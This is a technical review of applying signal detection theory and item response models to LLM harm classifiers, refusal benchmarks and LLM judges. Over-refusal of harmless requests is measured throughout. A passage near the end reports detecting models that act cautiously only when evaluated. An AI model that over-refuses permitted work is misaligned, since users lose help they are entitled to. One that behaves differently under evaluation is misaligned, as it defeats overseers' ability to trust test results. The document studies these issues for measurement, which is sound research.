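The pooled figures look like those of a single classifier with a threshold of 5 and noise of about 1.13, although the noise within each prompt is still 1. Pooling therefore makes a systematic shift look like noise. If a change of context also changes how the requests rank by harm, their scores correlate imperfectly across conditions and no single shift describes the change.

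If a model rates harm from 1 to 10 instead of answering "harmful" or "not harmful", it uses nine thresholds instead of one. Noise in one threshold makes ratings around it less consistent for every request, while noise in one request's score spreads that request's ratings across all the nearby thresholds. *Categorical Judgment with a Variable Decision Rule* (Rosner and Kochanski, 2016) fits a model in which every stimulus and every threshold has its own mean and standard deviation. With five stimuli and ten categories, the data contain 45 independent proportions, enough to estimate the 28 means and standard deviations and up to two other parameters. The paper gives three stimuli and four categories as the minimum, but by its own formula that design has 9 proportions for at least 12 parameters, so a usable experiment has to be larger. In simulations, 400 trials per stimulus gave useful information,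 and 4,000 recovered the parameters better. A harm study with five requests would need 20,000 model calls to run 4,000 trials on each.

Boundaries that vary independently can also fall out of order, so that on some runs the boundary between 6 and 7 lies above the one between 7 and 8. The threshold model then needs a rule for choosing a rating. One possible rule biases ratings upwards and another biases them downwards, so Rosner and Kochanski estimate how often the respondent uses each. It is also doubtful that a language model's boundaries vary independently. If a strict reading of the policy lowers all nine boundaries together, the ratings are the same as if the request's score had risen.

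Repeats can also separate run-to-run noise from differences between requests. In a double-pass experiment, the researcher presents the same items twice and records how often the two responses agree. According to *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, this agreement and the overall accuracy are enough to estimate an observer's internal noise relative to the variation between stimuli. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is in the middle, agreement is 67% when the noise equals that variation and 80% when the noise is half as large. *Forgetting in visual working memory* uses a version of this method for ratings. The estimate still mixes evidence noise with threshold noise. Cabrera, Lu and Dosher (2015), in *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*, combined ratings with repeated passes to separate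 the two.

### Discriminability and the criterion

Signal detection theory applies the threshold model to a whole set of requests with known labels. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful requests that receive the verdict "harmful", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless requests that receive it. With *z* as the inverse of Φ, the two main measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

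The theory assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the means, and it is negative when the model leans towards answering "harmful".

Suppose a classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a stricter prompt raises these to 96% and 35%. Its *d′* stays near 2.1 while *c* falls from −0.22 to −0.68, which means the classifier has become more likely to flag any message, harmful or not. A developer who looked only at the hit rate would see this as an improvement. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the stricter prompt catches 6 more of them but also flags 1,485 more harmless messages.

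Threshold noise lowers *d′* because the width of the distributions includes every source of variation. If the two groups of requests have means 2.5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, *d′* is 2.5. Adding threshold noise with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce it to 1.77, although the classifier has the same evidence. A low *d′* therefore doesn't prove that a classifier lacks information about harm.

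The criterion is also measured in standard deviations. *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction* converts it to stimulus units by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the distributions from which the experimenter drew the stimuli. Harm scores have no known standard deviation, so a criterion for harm can't be converted this way.

### Graded evidence

The zero point of *c* also depends on the benchmark. If all the harmless requests look alarming, the midpoint lies higher on the harm scale, and the same threshold produces a lower *c*. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a study of whether models recommend an action when it is warranted. In one example, models judge whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. A rule scores the action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it brings the room to its normal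 state, and "yes" is correct for scores above zero. The slope of a logistic curve fitted to the share of "yes" answers measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% measures the criterion on the same scale for every model.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. With reasoning turned off, they could locate the crossing point well for 21 models, and 18 of those answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. But the answers did not follow the smooth curve that the threshold model predicts. The share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and a step function predicted held-out answers as well as the logistic curve did. For the median model, the share levelled off near 50% after the jump instead of approaching 100%. In nine models it never reached 50%, so their crossing points come from the fitted curve and were not observed in the data.

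A model can appear to have a strict threshold because it prefers one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured action. A model that is reluctant to act should remain so after this change, while a preference for "no" should make it appear more willing to act. In 4 of the 16 models tested, the preference for "no" accounted for most of the apparent caution. The same check would suit a harm classifier, which could be asked both "Is this request harmful?" and "Is this request safe?".

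Dong and colleagues also used different kinds of training to change the criterion and the sensitivity. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations they had shifted towards "yes". The crossing point moved towards action in all four models, significantly in three. No slope changed significantly, although for two models the data could not rule out a meaningful change in slope. Training on correct answers raised the slope in all four models and brought the crossing point close to zero.

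No comparable rule exists for harm, so researchers have to write requests at several severity levels by hand. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-3 refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of harmful requests at four severity levels. The repeated 17% suggests about six requests per level, which is too few to fit a curve. Still, the model refused so rarely that its refusals would be a poor measure of any harm score.

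*Hearing in categories aids speech streaming at the "cocktail party"*, a study of speech perception, notes that a shallow curve in a two-choice task may reflect either noise or a gradual change in perception. Similarly, a shallow curve for harm may come from a noisy classifier or from one whose scores rise slowly with severity. The study describes ratings as a proposed way to distinguish the two explanations. In its data, the slopes of the two-choice curves did not correlate with the noise in listeners' ratings (r = 0.06), so a shallow slope alone is weak evidence of noise.

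### System prompts

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies signal detection theory to refusals by 13 models. Refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit, and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm. The system prompts come from eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family has three levels of clarity (vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases) and three wordings at each level, which makes 72 prompts in total.

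The ten open-weight models each received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest. XSTest contains safe requests that look dangerous, along with unsafe counterparts. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor explains after excluding the variance explained by the other factors.

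| Models and requests | Prompt family: *d′* | Prompt family: *c* | Clarity: *d′* | Clarity: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, available requests | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

Prompt family significantly affected both *d′* and *c*, while clarity affected only *c*. The choice of model had a much larger effect than either, with effect sizes of 0.914 for *d′* and 0.942 for *c*.

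Every model refused more readily when prompts emphasised refusal (average *c* = 0.302) than when they emphasised answering (average *c* = 0.553). Replacing vague prompts with explicit ones that had a fallback lowered average *c* from 0.506 to 0.363, while average *d′* went from 2.36 to 2.41. With these average values, refusals rise from about 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of safe ones.

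The title's claim also holds in these raw units. The refusal and answering prompts differed by 0.25 in *c*, which is equivalent to moving both *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) by 0.25 in the same direction. The significant differences in *d′* between prompt families were at most 0.21, equivalent to moving each by about 0.1 in opposite directions. System prompts therefore affected discriminability, but less than they affected *c*.

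The results for the frontier models are much less certain. The matched set contains only 8 unsafe requests, and repeating them under different wordings of the system prompt does not add independent observations. The standard correction for rates of 0% and 100% also limits *d′* in small samples, so a model with no errors on 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests under three wordings would score about 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *d′* of 4.08, the highest in the study, is therefore weak evidence that it discriminates better than models tested on 850 requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty responses caused by provider filters. If those filters stop the most obviously harmful requests, the remaining data understate how well the whole system separates harmful from harmless requests.

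Stating a numerical threshold in the prompt may have little effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models would withhold an answer when the answer's stated probability of being correct fell below a stated threshold. When that threshold rose by 0.40, the effective thresholds of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and that of Tulu 3 fell. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates such effective thresholds by modeling abstention as a logistic function of the imposed threshold, the model's confidence and the difficulty of the question, then finding the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Both papers study factual questions or similar tasks, but the same method could test whether a harm classifier follows a numerical cutoff in its policy.

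### Temperature

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the temperature acts like shifting the threshold. The test used factual questions, so the results concern correct and incorrect answers rather than harmful and harmless requests. Two versions of Llama 3 8B and one of Mistral 7B each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli treated correct answers as the signal and used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the evidence.

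If temperature only moved the threshold, *c* would change but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) would stay constant. Here the AUC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher probability than a random incorrect one. Cacioli allowed for a difference in AUC of up to 0.016. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, *c* changed, but the AUC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146 in the six combinations of model and question set. This rise did not come from better accuracy. For example, the base version of Llama answered 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at temperature 0.1 and 33.6% at temperature 2. Higher temperatures changed the answers and spread out their probabilities, which made correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart.

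Scoring errors add some doubt. A human check found that the scoring program had a missed-match rate of 30.1%, where a missed match is a correct answer marked wrong. Cacioli argues that these errors don't affect comparisons between temperatures, because the same questions produce the same verbose answers each time. This argument is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

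The result does not carry over directly to harm classification, where the request and its label stay the same at every temperature. For a one-token verdict, temperature should in theory have the opposite effect on discriminability. Suppose the raw score for "harmful" is 3 above the score for "harmless" on a harmful request and 1 below it on a harmless request. At temperature 1, the classifier flags the harmful request 95% of the time and the harmless one 27% of the time. At temperature 2, the rates are 82% and 38%. Calculated from these rates, *d′* falls from 2.29 to 1.22 and *c* moves from −0.53 to −0.30. The threshold has not moved, since the classifier is still more likely to answer "harmful" whenever that answer has the higher raw score. *c* changes because it is measured in units of the noise, which has doubled.

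Cacioli also tried cautious and permissive system prompts. The cautious prompt moved *c* by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, so the pattern that Gupta and Tanwisuth found for refusals may not hold for other tasks.

### Unequal variances

The formula for *d′* assumes that harmful and harmless requests have equally variable scores. This assumption may be wrong, for example if harmful requests range from obvious to heavily disguised while harmless ones are more alike. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.67. With the threshold at 1.6, the hit rate is 71%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and *d′* is 2.14. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 changes the rates to 90% and 34%, and *d′* falls to 1.66 even though the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones has not changed.

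Researchers can detect this by measuring the two rates at several thresholds and plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). Under the normal model the points form a straight line, and its slope *m* is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful ones. A slope of 1 supports the equal-variance assumption. Otherwise an adjusted measure is available:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+m^2}}\;\bigl[z(H) - m\,z(F)\bigr]$$

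In the example, *m* is 0.6, and *d<sub>a</sub>* is 1.82 at both thresholds. Cacioli's printed formula multiplies *z*(*H*) by the ratio, which is correct only if the ratio is the inverse of the one the paper defines.

Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which suggests that the evidence for correct answers was more variable than the evidence for incorrect ones. However, the fitted models gave variance ratios of 1.17 and 1.38 for the base version of Llama, which imply the reverse. The adjusted measure, *d<sub>a</sub>*, also ranked Mistral well above the instruction-tuned Llama on TriviaQA at temperature 1 (1.97 against 1.39), while the AUC, which assumes no particular distribution, ranked it below (0.713 against 0.773). Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.713 corresponds to a *d<sub>a</sub>* of only about 0.80. Cacioli reports that the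 way the data were grouped inflated Mistral's *d<sub>a</sub>*, so the AUC is more reliable here.

Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal variances, which could explain part of the small effect of prompt family on *d′*. Prompts that emphasised answering had the highest *c* and a higher *d′* than two other families. If harmful requests had more variable scores, assuming equal variances would inflate *d′* in this direction. With the variances in the example, raising *c* by 0.25 would raise *d′* by about 0.13 even if the evidence stayed the same. The eight prompt families give several points per model, so a fitted slope could test the assumption, provided the prompts mainly move the threshold.

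### Benchmark labels as truth

Whether a response counts as a hit or a false alarm also depends on the benchmark label. If 5% of the requests labeled harmful and 5% of those labeled harmless are mislabeled, a classifier with true hit and false-alarm rates of 90% and 20% appears to have rates of 86.5% and 23.5%, and its *d′* falls from 2.12 to 1.83. The drop is larger for better classifiers. Even one that makes no mistakes would appear to have a *d′* of 3.29, so label errors can hide most of the difference between two very good classifiers. Errors in only one group also distort *c*. For example, harmless requests labeled "harmful" lower the hit rate, which makes a classifier look more permissive than it is.

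The choice of requests can affect *d′* even when the labels are right. All 250 safe requests in Gupta and Tanwisuth's main set came from XSTest, while 400 of the 600 unsafe ones came from HarmBench. A model could therefore achieve a high *d′* by responding to differences in style between the benchmarks, without recognising harm. The 28-request comparison used only XSTest and produced the same pattern of prompt effects, so this problem casts more doubt on the absolute values of *d′* than on the main finding.

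The response label can be wrong too. Gupta and Tanwisuth used Llama-3.1-8B to sort responses into six categories without showing it the request, and they counted only outright refusals as hits. A model that declined to reproduce a long book excerpt but offered a summary would count as missing an unsafe request. One human rater agreed with the automated label on 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models. Of the 27 responses that the rater labelled as safe help, the automated process labelled 15 as compliance and 6 as refusal, so similar responses could count as hits or misses.

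The benchmark's label for a contested request records only one of the verdicts that people disagree about, and giving the other verdict lowers a classifier's *d′*. An evaluator with several human labels per request can avoid this by calculating *d′* only on requests where the annotators agree and reporting the verdict probabilities for contested requests separately.

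## Item response models for requests and classifiers

A threshold model fitted to one classifier gives no common scale for comparing it with another. Item response models provide one by fitting many classifiers and requests together. Psychologists developed them for tests in which some questions are harder than others and not everyone answers the same ones. Test-takers are called respondents and questions are called items. In the simplest application to safety, each language model is a respondent and each request is an item.

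### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The Rasch model gives each respondent *m* a position θ<sub>m</sub> and each item *j* a position *b<sub>j</sub>* on a single line. If a positive response is the verdict "harmful", then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the classifier's readiness to flag, and *b* is the readiness at which a classifier flags this request half the time. A request for a bomb recipe has a low *b* because almost every classifier flags it, while a question about sharpening kitchen knives has a high *b*. In the threshold model, −*b* is the latent harm score and −θ is the decision threshold. The item response model adds the assumption that a given request has the same harm score for every classifier, and this assumption creates the common scale.

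The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* for each item, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose a classifier lies 1 unit above a request. If the request has a discrimination of 0.5, the verdict probability is σ(0.5), or 62%. If the discrimination is 2, the probability is σ(2), or 88%. The table gives probabilities for other distances.

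| Classifier's position minus the request's | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A request with high discrimination separates classifiers just below its position from those just above it. The Rasch model weights all requests equally, so two classifiers that flag the same number of requests get the same θ. The two-parameter model gives more weight to flags on requests with high discrimination.

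Researchers disagree about which model to use. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. However, the Rasch model scored better on seven of them by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. *Rating the Raters* (2026) defends the Rasch tradition on principle. In that tradition, researchers should treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the trait, not as a reason to make the model more flexible.

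Discriminations also call for caution because a few hundred respondents give poor estimates of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, fitted each half separately and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior distributions that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

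### Skill or readiness to flag

The formulas don't specify who the respondents are or what a positive response means. An experimenter could treat 20 wordings of one classifier's instructions as 20 respondents, and their positions would then show which wordings make the classifier stricter. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) treats human annotators as respondents and labelling tasks as items.

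The choice of positive response determines what θ measures. In this invented example, three classifiers each label 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Classifier | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Correct verdicts | "Harmful" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98 | 60 | 69% | 79% |
| Lenient | 40 | 2 | 69% | 21% |
| Accurate | 90 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

If a positive response is a correct verdict, θ estimates skill. The accurate classifier then ranks first, and the strict and lenient ones tie even though they behave in opposite ways. If a positive response is a "harmful" verdict, θ estimates how readily a classifier flags requests, so the accurate classifier falls between the strict and lenient ones. The two scorings correspond loosely to *d′* and *c* in signal detection theory.

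When every request in a benchmark is harmful, the two scorings are identical, and a high "safety ability" may only mean that a language model refuses often. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence of this. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If the harmful-request benchmarks mainly measured skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard should have been positive.

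A high safety ability can reflect a lack of knowledge. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) include a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons and score a correct answer as unsafe. A language model that knows no biology would therefore have a high safety ability on that test.

Scoring verdicts as correct also requires a label for every request, but Wullschleger and colleagues show how to estimate the labels from the verdicts. Their method starts from the majority vote, estimates the annotators' abilities, uses these to revise the labels, and repeats. On most of their six datasets, the estimated traits correlated strongly with those from a fit that used the true labels. But in the Rasch and two-parameter models, reversing every label and the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities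 unchanged, so the data alone can't show whether the majority is mostly right or mostly wrong. The method assumes the majority is mostly right by starting from its vote. It would also assign a single "true" label to a contested request. Scoring verdicts as "flagged" avoids this problem because it needs no label.

### Graded ratings

For judges that return ratings, the graded response model gives each step on the scale its own threshold:

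$$P(Y \ge k) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\bigr)$$

Here θ is the position of the thing being rated, β<sub>k</sub> is the threshold for a rating of at least *k*, and α is the discrimination. The probability of a rating of exactly *k* is the probability of at least *k* minus the probability of at least *k* + 1. Suppose a judge rates harm from 1 to 4 with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. A request at 0.5 gets at least a 2 with probability 95%, at least a 3 with probability 73%, and a 4 with probability 27%. So the judge rates it 1, 2, 3 and 4 about 5%, 22%, 46% and 27% of the time.

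Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used this model to test whether small changes to a judge's prompt alter its ratings. Seven judges rated summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images at temperature zero, each using four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The model treats the prompt versions as test items, each with its own discrimination and thresholds, and the rated texts and images as respondents, each with a single latent quality across all four versions.

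Choi and colleagues report two measures. Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than estimation error, and they accept values above 0.7. Prompt consistency, *C<sub>V</sub>*, measures how much the spread of latent quality among things given the same rating changes between prompt versions, and they accept values below 0.1.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on summaries, with a *C<sub>V</sub>* of 0.05 or 0.06 on three of the four criteria and reliability of at least 0.90 on all of them. On images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had reliabilities of 0.92 to 0.94 but *C<sub>V</sub>* values of 1.00 to 1.32. A judge can therefore separate good images from bad ones under any single prompt but group them differently when the prompt changes.

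Changes to the instructions had mixed effects. In tests on conversations, when detailed instructions also asked the judge to reason first, GPT-4o's *C<sub>V</sub>* for naturalness fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini's *C<sub>V</sub>* rose on all five criteria.

*C<sub>V</sub>* does not detect a uniform shift in a judge's strictness, which would matter for harm ratings. If a rewording made a judge one point stricter about everything, the same requests would still be grouped together under new numbers. The spread within each group would stay the same and *C<sub>V</sub>* would be zero, apart from effects at the ends of the scale. An evaluator can detect such a shift by comparing the fitted thresholds. With one rating per version, *C<sub>V</sub>* also includes the variation that identical reruns would have produced.

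Many-facet Rasch models treat strictness directly, as a property of each judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to human and machine ratings of summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating } c+1)}{P(\text{rating } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The four terms are the quality of summary *i*, the severity of rater *r*, the difficulty of scoring well on dimension *d*, and the threshold between neighbouring ratings. *Rating the Raters* uses the same kind of model for raters of online comments. For a binary harm verdict, if one judge flags a request half the time, a judge one unit less severe flags it 27% of the time.

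Differences of this kind can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve judges score the same essays repeatedly, and the choice of judge affected severity more than anything else. On one set of essays, marked out of 1,000, the most and least severe judges were 219 points apart. On another, the spread among judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for two trained humans. Harm classification is a different task from essay marking, but a harm rating with a fixed cutoff would be exposed to the same problem.

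### One response per request

The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is, to their knowledge, the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks. It covers up to 192 language models and 5,255 items, or 5,067 after they removed items that were unanswered or didn't vary between language models. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. The other three test over-refusal, handling of health requests, and truthfulness. Each language model answered each item once, at temperature zero, and the benchmark's own judge scored the answer.

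Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the abilities of the 134 language models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm. Oddly, Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, grouped with the truthfulness questions. Different statistical criteria gave different numbers of factors, and the researchers regard only the finding that there are at least two as robust.

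The fitted curves also make shorter tests possible. An item's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which peaks when *P* is 50%, so an item is most informative about respondents near its position. Using about ten items chosen to suit each language model, the researchers estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random items. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and by 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

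A further test measured how well a person-fit statistic detects language models that behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. The statistic measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for someone of the estimated ability. Some language models were given system prompts to be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on some. The statistic flagged at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with uniform caution, because a language model that is cautious about everything looks like an ordinary strict one. The threshold was set so that 10% of unaltered language models would also be flagged, and each percentage is based on about 30 runs.

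A design that collects one response per model for each request can't measure run-to-run variation. Suppose ten language models have the same θ, and the fitted curve gives each a 70% chance of refusing a certain request. Each model might refuse it in 70% of runs, or seven might always refuse it and three never. One response from each would show about seven refusals in the first case and exactly seven in the second, so the fitted curve would be nearly the same. The 70% therefore describes the group, and each model might still give the same answer on every run. Sampling at temperature zero makes the problem worse because it hides most of a model's uncertainty.

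Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated some items in a separate check on 16 hosted language models. A typical model's results differed between repeats on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, where a trained classifier does the scoring, and on 25% of items in TruthfulQA, where the score depends on whether a similarity measure passes a cutoff. The scoring method probably explains much of the difference, although the questions also differ. The fitted item response models did not include these results.

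The highest ability estimates are also poorly supported when each request gets only one response. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that ability estimates still separate language models whose raw scores are all close to 100%. On one set of 1,000 requests, two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of ability. However, the higher-scoring model gave only one unsafe response. A second unsafe response on a rerun would double that count, so much of the apparent separation could be due to chance.

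### Repeated trials and local dependence

Repeats fit naturally into these models. If a language model answers the same request *N* times, the number of positive responses replaces the single yes or no:

$$k_{mj} \sim \text{Binomial}\bigl(N,\ \sigma(\theta_m - b_j)\bigr)$$

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used this form with *N* = 40. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, measures refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal and two other behaviours, each on its own Rasch scale. They set the scales using nine open-weight language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They kept a request only if at least one of the nine models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. Passing a harmful request means refusing it. This rule concentrates trials where they are most informative, since a trial at a 50% pass rate carries about five times as much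 information as one at 95%.

The resulting scale was fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues removed one of the nine language models and refitted the scale, the order of the requests barely changed (rank correlations were at least 0.978), and the removed model's own position never moved by more than 0.082 units. Results for new models again suggest that strictness affects the scores. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.60 on refusing harmful requests, far above the panel's maximum of 1.05, but −2.20 on over-refusal, well below the panel's minimum of −1.27.

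Because of the selection rule, flip rates from such a test don't apply to ordinary traffic. If a language model refuses a request between 20% and 80% of the time, two runs on it will disagree at least 32% of the time.

Wang and colleagues state that 40 trials carry 40 times the information of one. That is true for the probability that a language model refuses one particular request, but not for its general tendency to refuse, because repeats of one request share whatever is peculiar to it. For example, a classifier that has learned to treat a certain trade name as suspicious will tend to flag a harmless request containing that name in all ten repeats. Those ten verdicts provide little information about how the classifier treats other requests.

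If the correlation between repeats of the same request is *r*, then *n* repeats carry as much information about the general tendency as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent responses. With *r* = 0.5, ten repeats are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Forty are worth 1.95, and no number of repeats is worth more than 2. A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. It would arise if a classifier flagged half of all requests 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time.

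The formula can be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of calls between different requests and repeats. If *r* = 0.5 and the overall flag rate is near 50%, sending 1,000 different requests once each estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Sending 100 requests ten times each takes the same number of calls but gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The second design is still the right one for studying how verdicts on the same request vary.

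An item response model removes part of this correlation because it allows for some requests being easier to flag than others. The rest comes from a particular language model departing from the curve on a particular request. Item response models rely on local independence, the assumption that responses are unrelated once the positions of the respondent and the item are known. Shared departures violate this assumption and produce local dependence.

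The data from Wang and colleagues show signs of local dependence. On harmful requests selected to lie near each language model's 50% point, predicted and observed refusal rates typically differed by about 0.19, while chance error from 40 trials is only about 0.08. Subtracting the chance error leaves a residual correlation of roughly 0.12, which means that 40 repeats give about as much information as 7 independent responses. This estimate is crude because it includes errors in the requests' estimated positions, and choosing requests to suit each language model may have exaggerated the misfit. However, removing one language model also shifted the requests' positions 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as in data simulated from the fitted Rasch model, which is another sign of local dependence. The reported standard errors for new language models, around 0.03 units, therefore probably understate the uncertainty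 about those models' general tendencies.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests for local dependence in a judge that checks answers against several criteria. After fitting the model, it computes the difference between each verdict and its predicted probability, then correlates these residuals for every pair of criteria. It also simulates data in which local independence holds exactly, and flags any pair whose correlation is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. The same test could compare two repeated harm verdicts on each request. A positive correlation between their residuals would show that something the model leaves out affects both verdicts.

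### Probability responses

If a classifier reveals the probability of its verdict token, a researcher can put that number into the model in place of repeats. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this with a fractional-response model. A response *q* with predicted value μ contributes

$$q\log\mu + (1-q)\log(1-\mu)$$

to the quantity that the fit maximises. When *q* is 0 or 1, this is the usual expression for a binary response, so both kinds of data can inform the same positions. A language model that reveals only its labels can then share a scale with one that reveals probabilities.

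A probability carries more information than a single label, so using probabilities should make the estimates more precise. The evidence for this comes from simulations. With 100 respondents and 100 items, fits to probabilities alone recovered the true values best. Adding 50 respondents who gave probabilities to 100 who gave binary labels improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 who gave binary labels. But when Takayama and Shimizu added respondents who gave binary labels to 100 who gave probabilities, the errors grew at first because the fit gave the noisier binary labels equal weight.

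The simulations assumed that binary responses and probabilities have the same average, and that probabilities vary less around it. Takayama and Shimizu describe the lower variance as a design choice that they did not calibrate to real systems. The assumption of equal averages failed in their application to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. For 22 language models with both kinds of record, ability estimates tended to be higher from the binary records. Much of the gap probably comes from turning probabilities into labels. A language model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average probability of 0.6, but it answers every question correctly at temperature zero, so its binary average is 1.

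Harm verdicts would have the same problem if a researcher combined one classifier's temperature-zero labels with another's probabilities. Labels sampled at temperature 1 avoid this mismatch. If the classifier reasons before answering, the token probability from one run is only one draw.

Probability responses don't solve local dependence. An exact verdict probability is equivalent to unlimited repeats of a request, which are worth only two independent responses when the within-request correlation is 0.5. Takayama and Shimizu similarly point out that querying one language model again doesn't create a new respondent. Precision about requests depends mainly on how many different language models answer them, and precision about a language model depends on how many different requests it answers. They account for this in their standard errors by treating all responses from one respondent, or all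 responses to one item, as a single cluster. This handles dependence within a cluster but not between related language models.

### Is "harmful refusal" one trait?

The item response models described so far place each language model at a single point on a line. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is justified for refusing harmful requests in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used published results from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines several benchmarks. On three of its four relevant datasets, language models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which was too little variation to analyse. That left HarmBench, with 81 language models and 398 items. A response passed only if two judges both gave it a perfect score.

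HarmBench contains direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted models to the rest, and compared how well they predicted the hidden responses using log-loss, where lower is better and predicting 50% every time gives 0.69. A two-parameter model with a single trait scored 0.470, while one with a separate trait for each kind of request scored 0.258.

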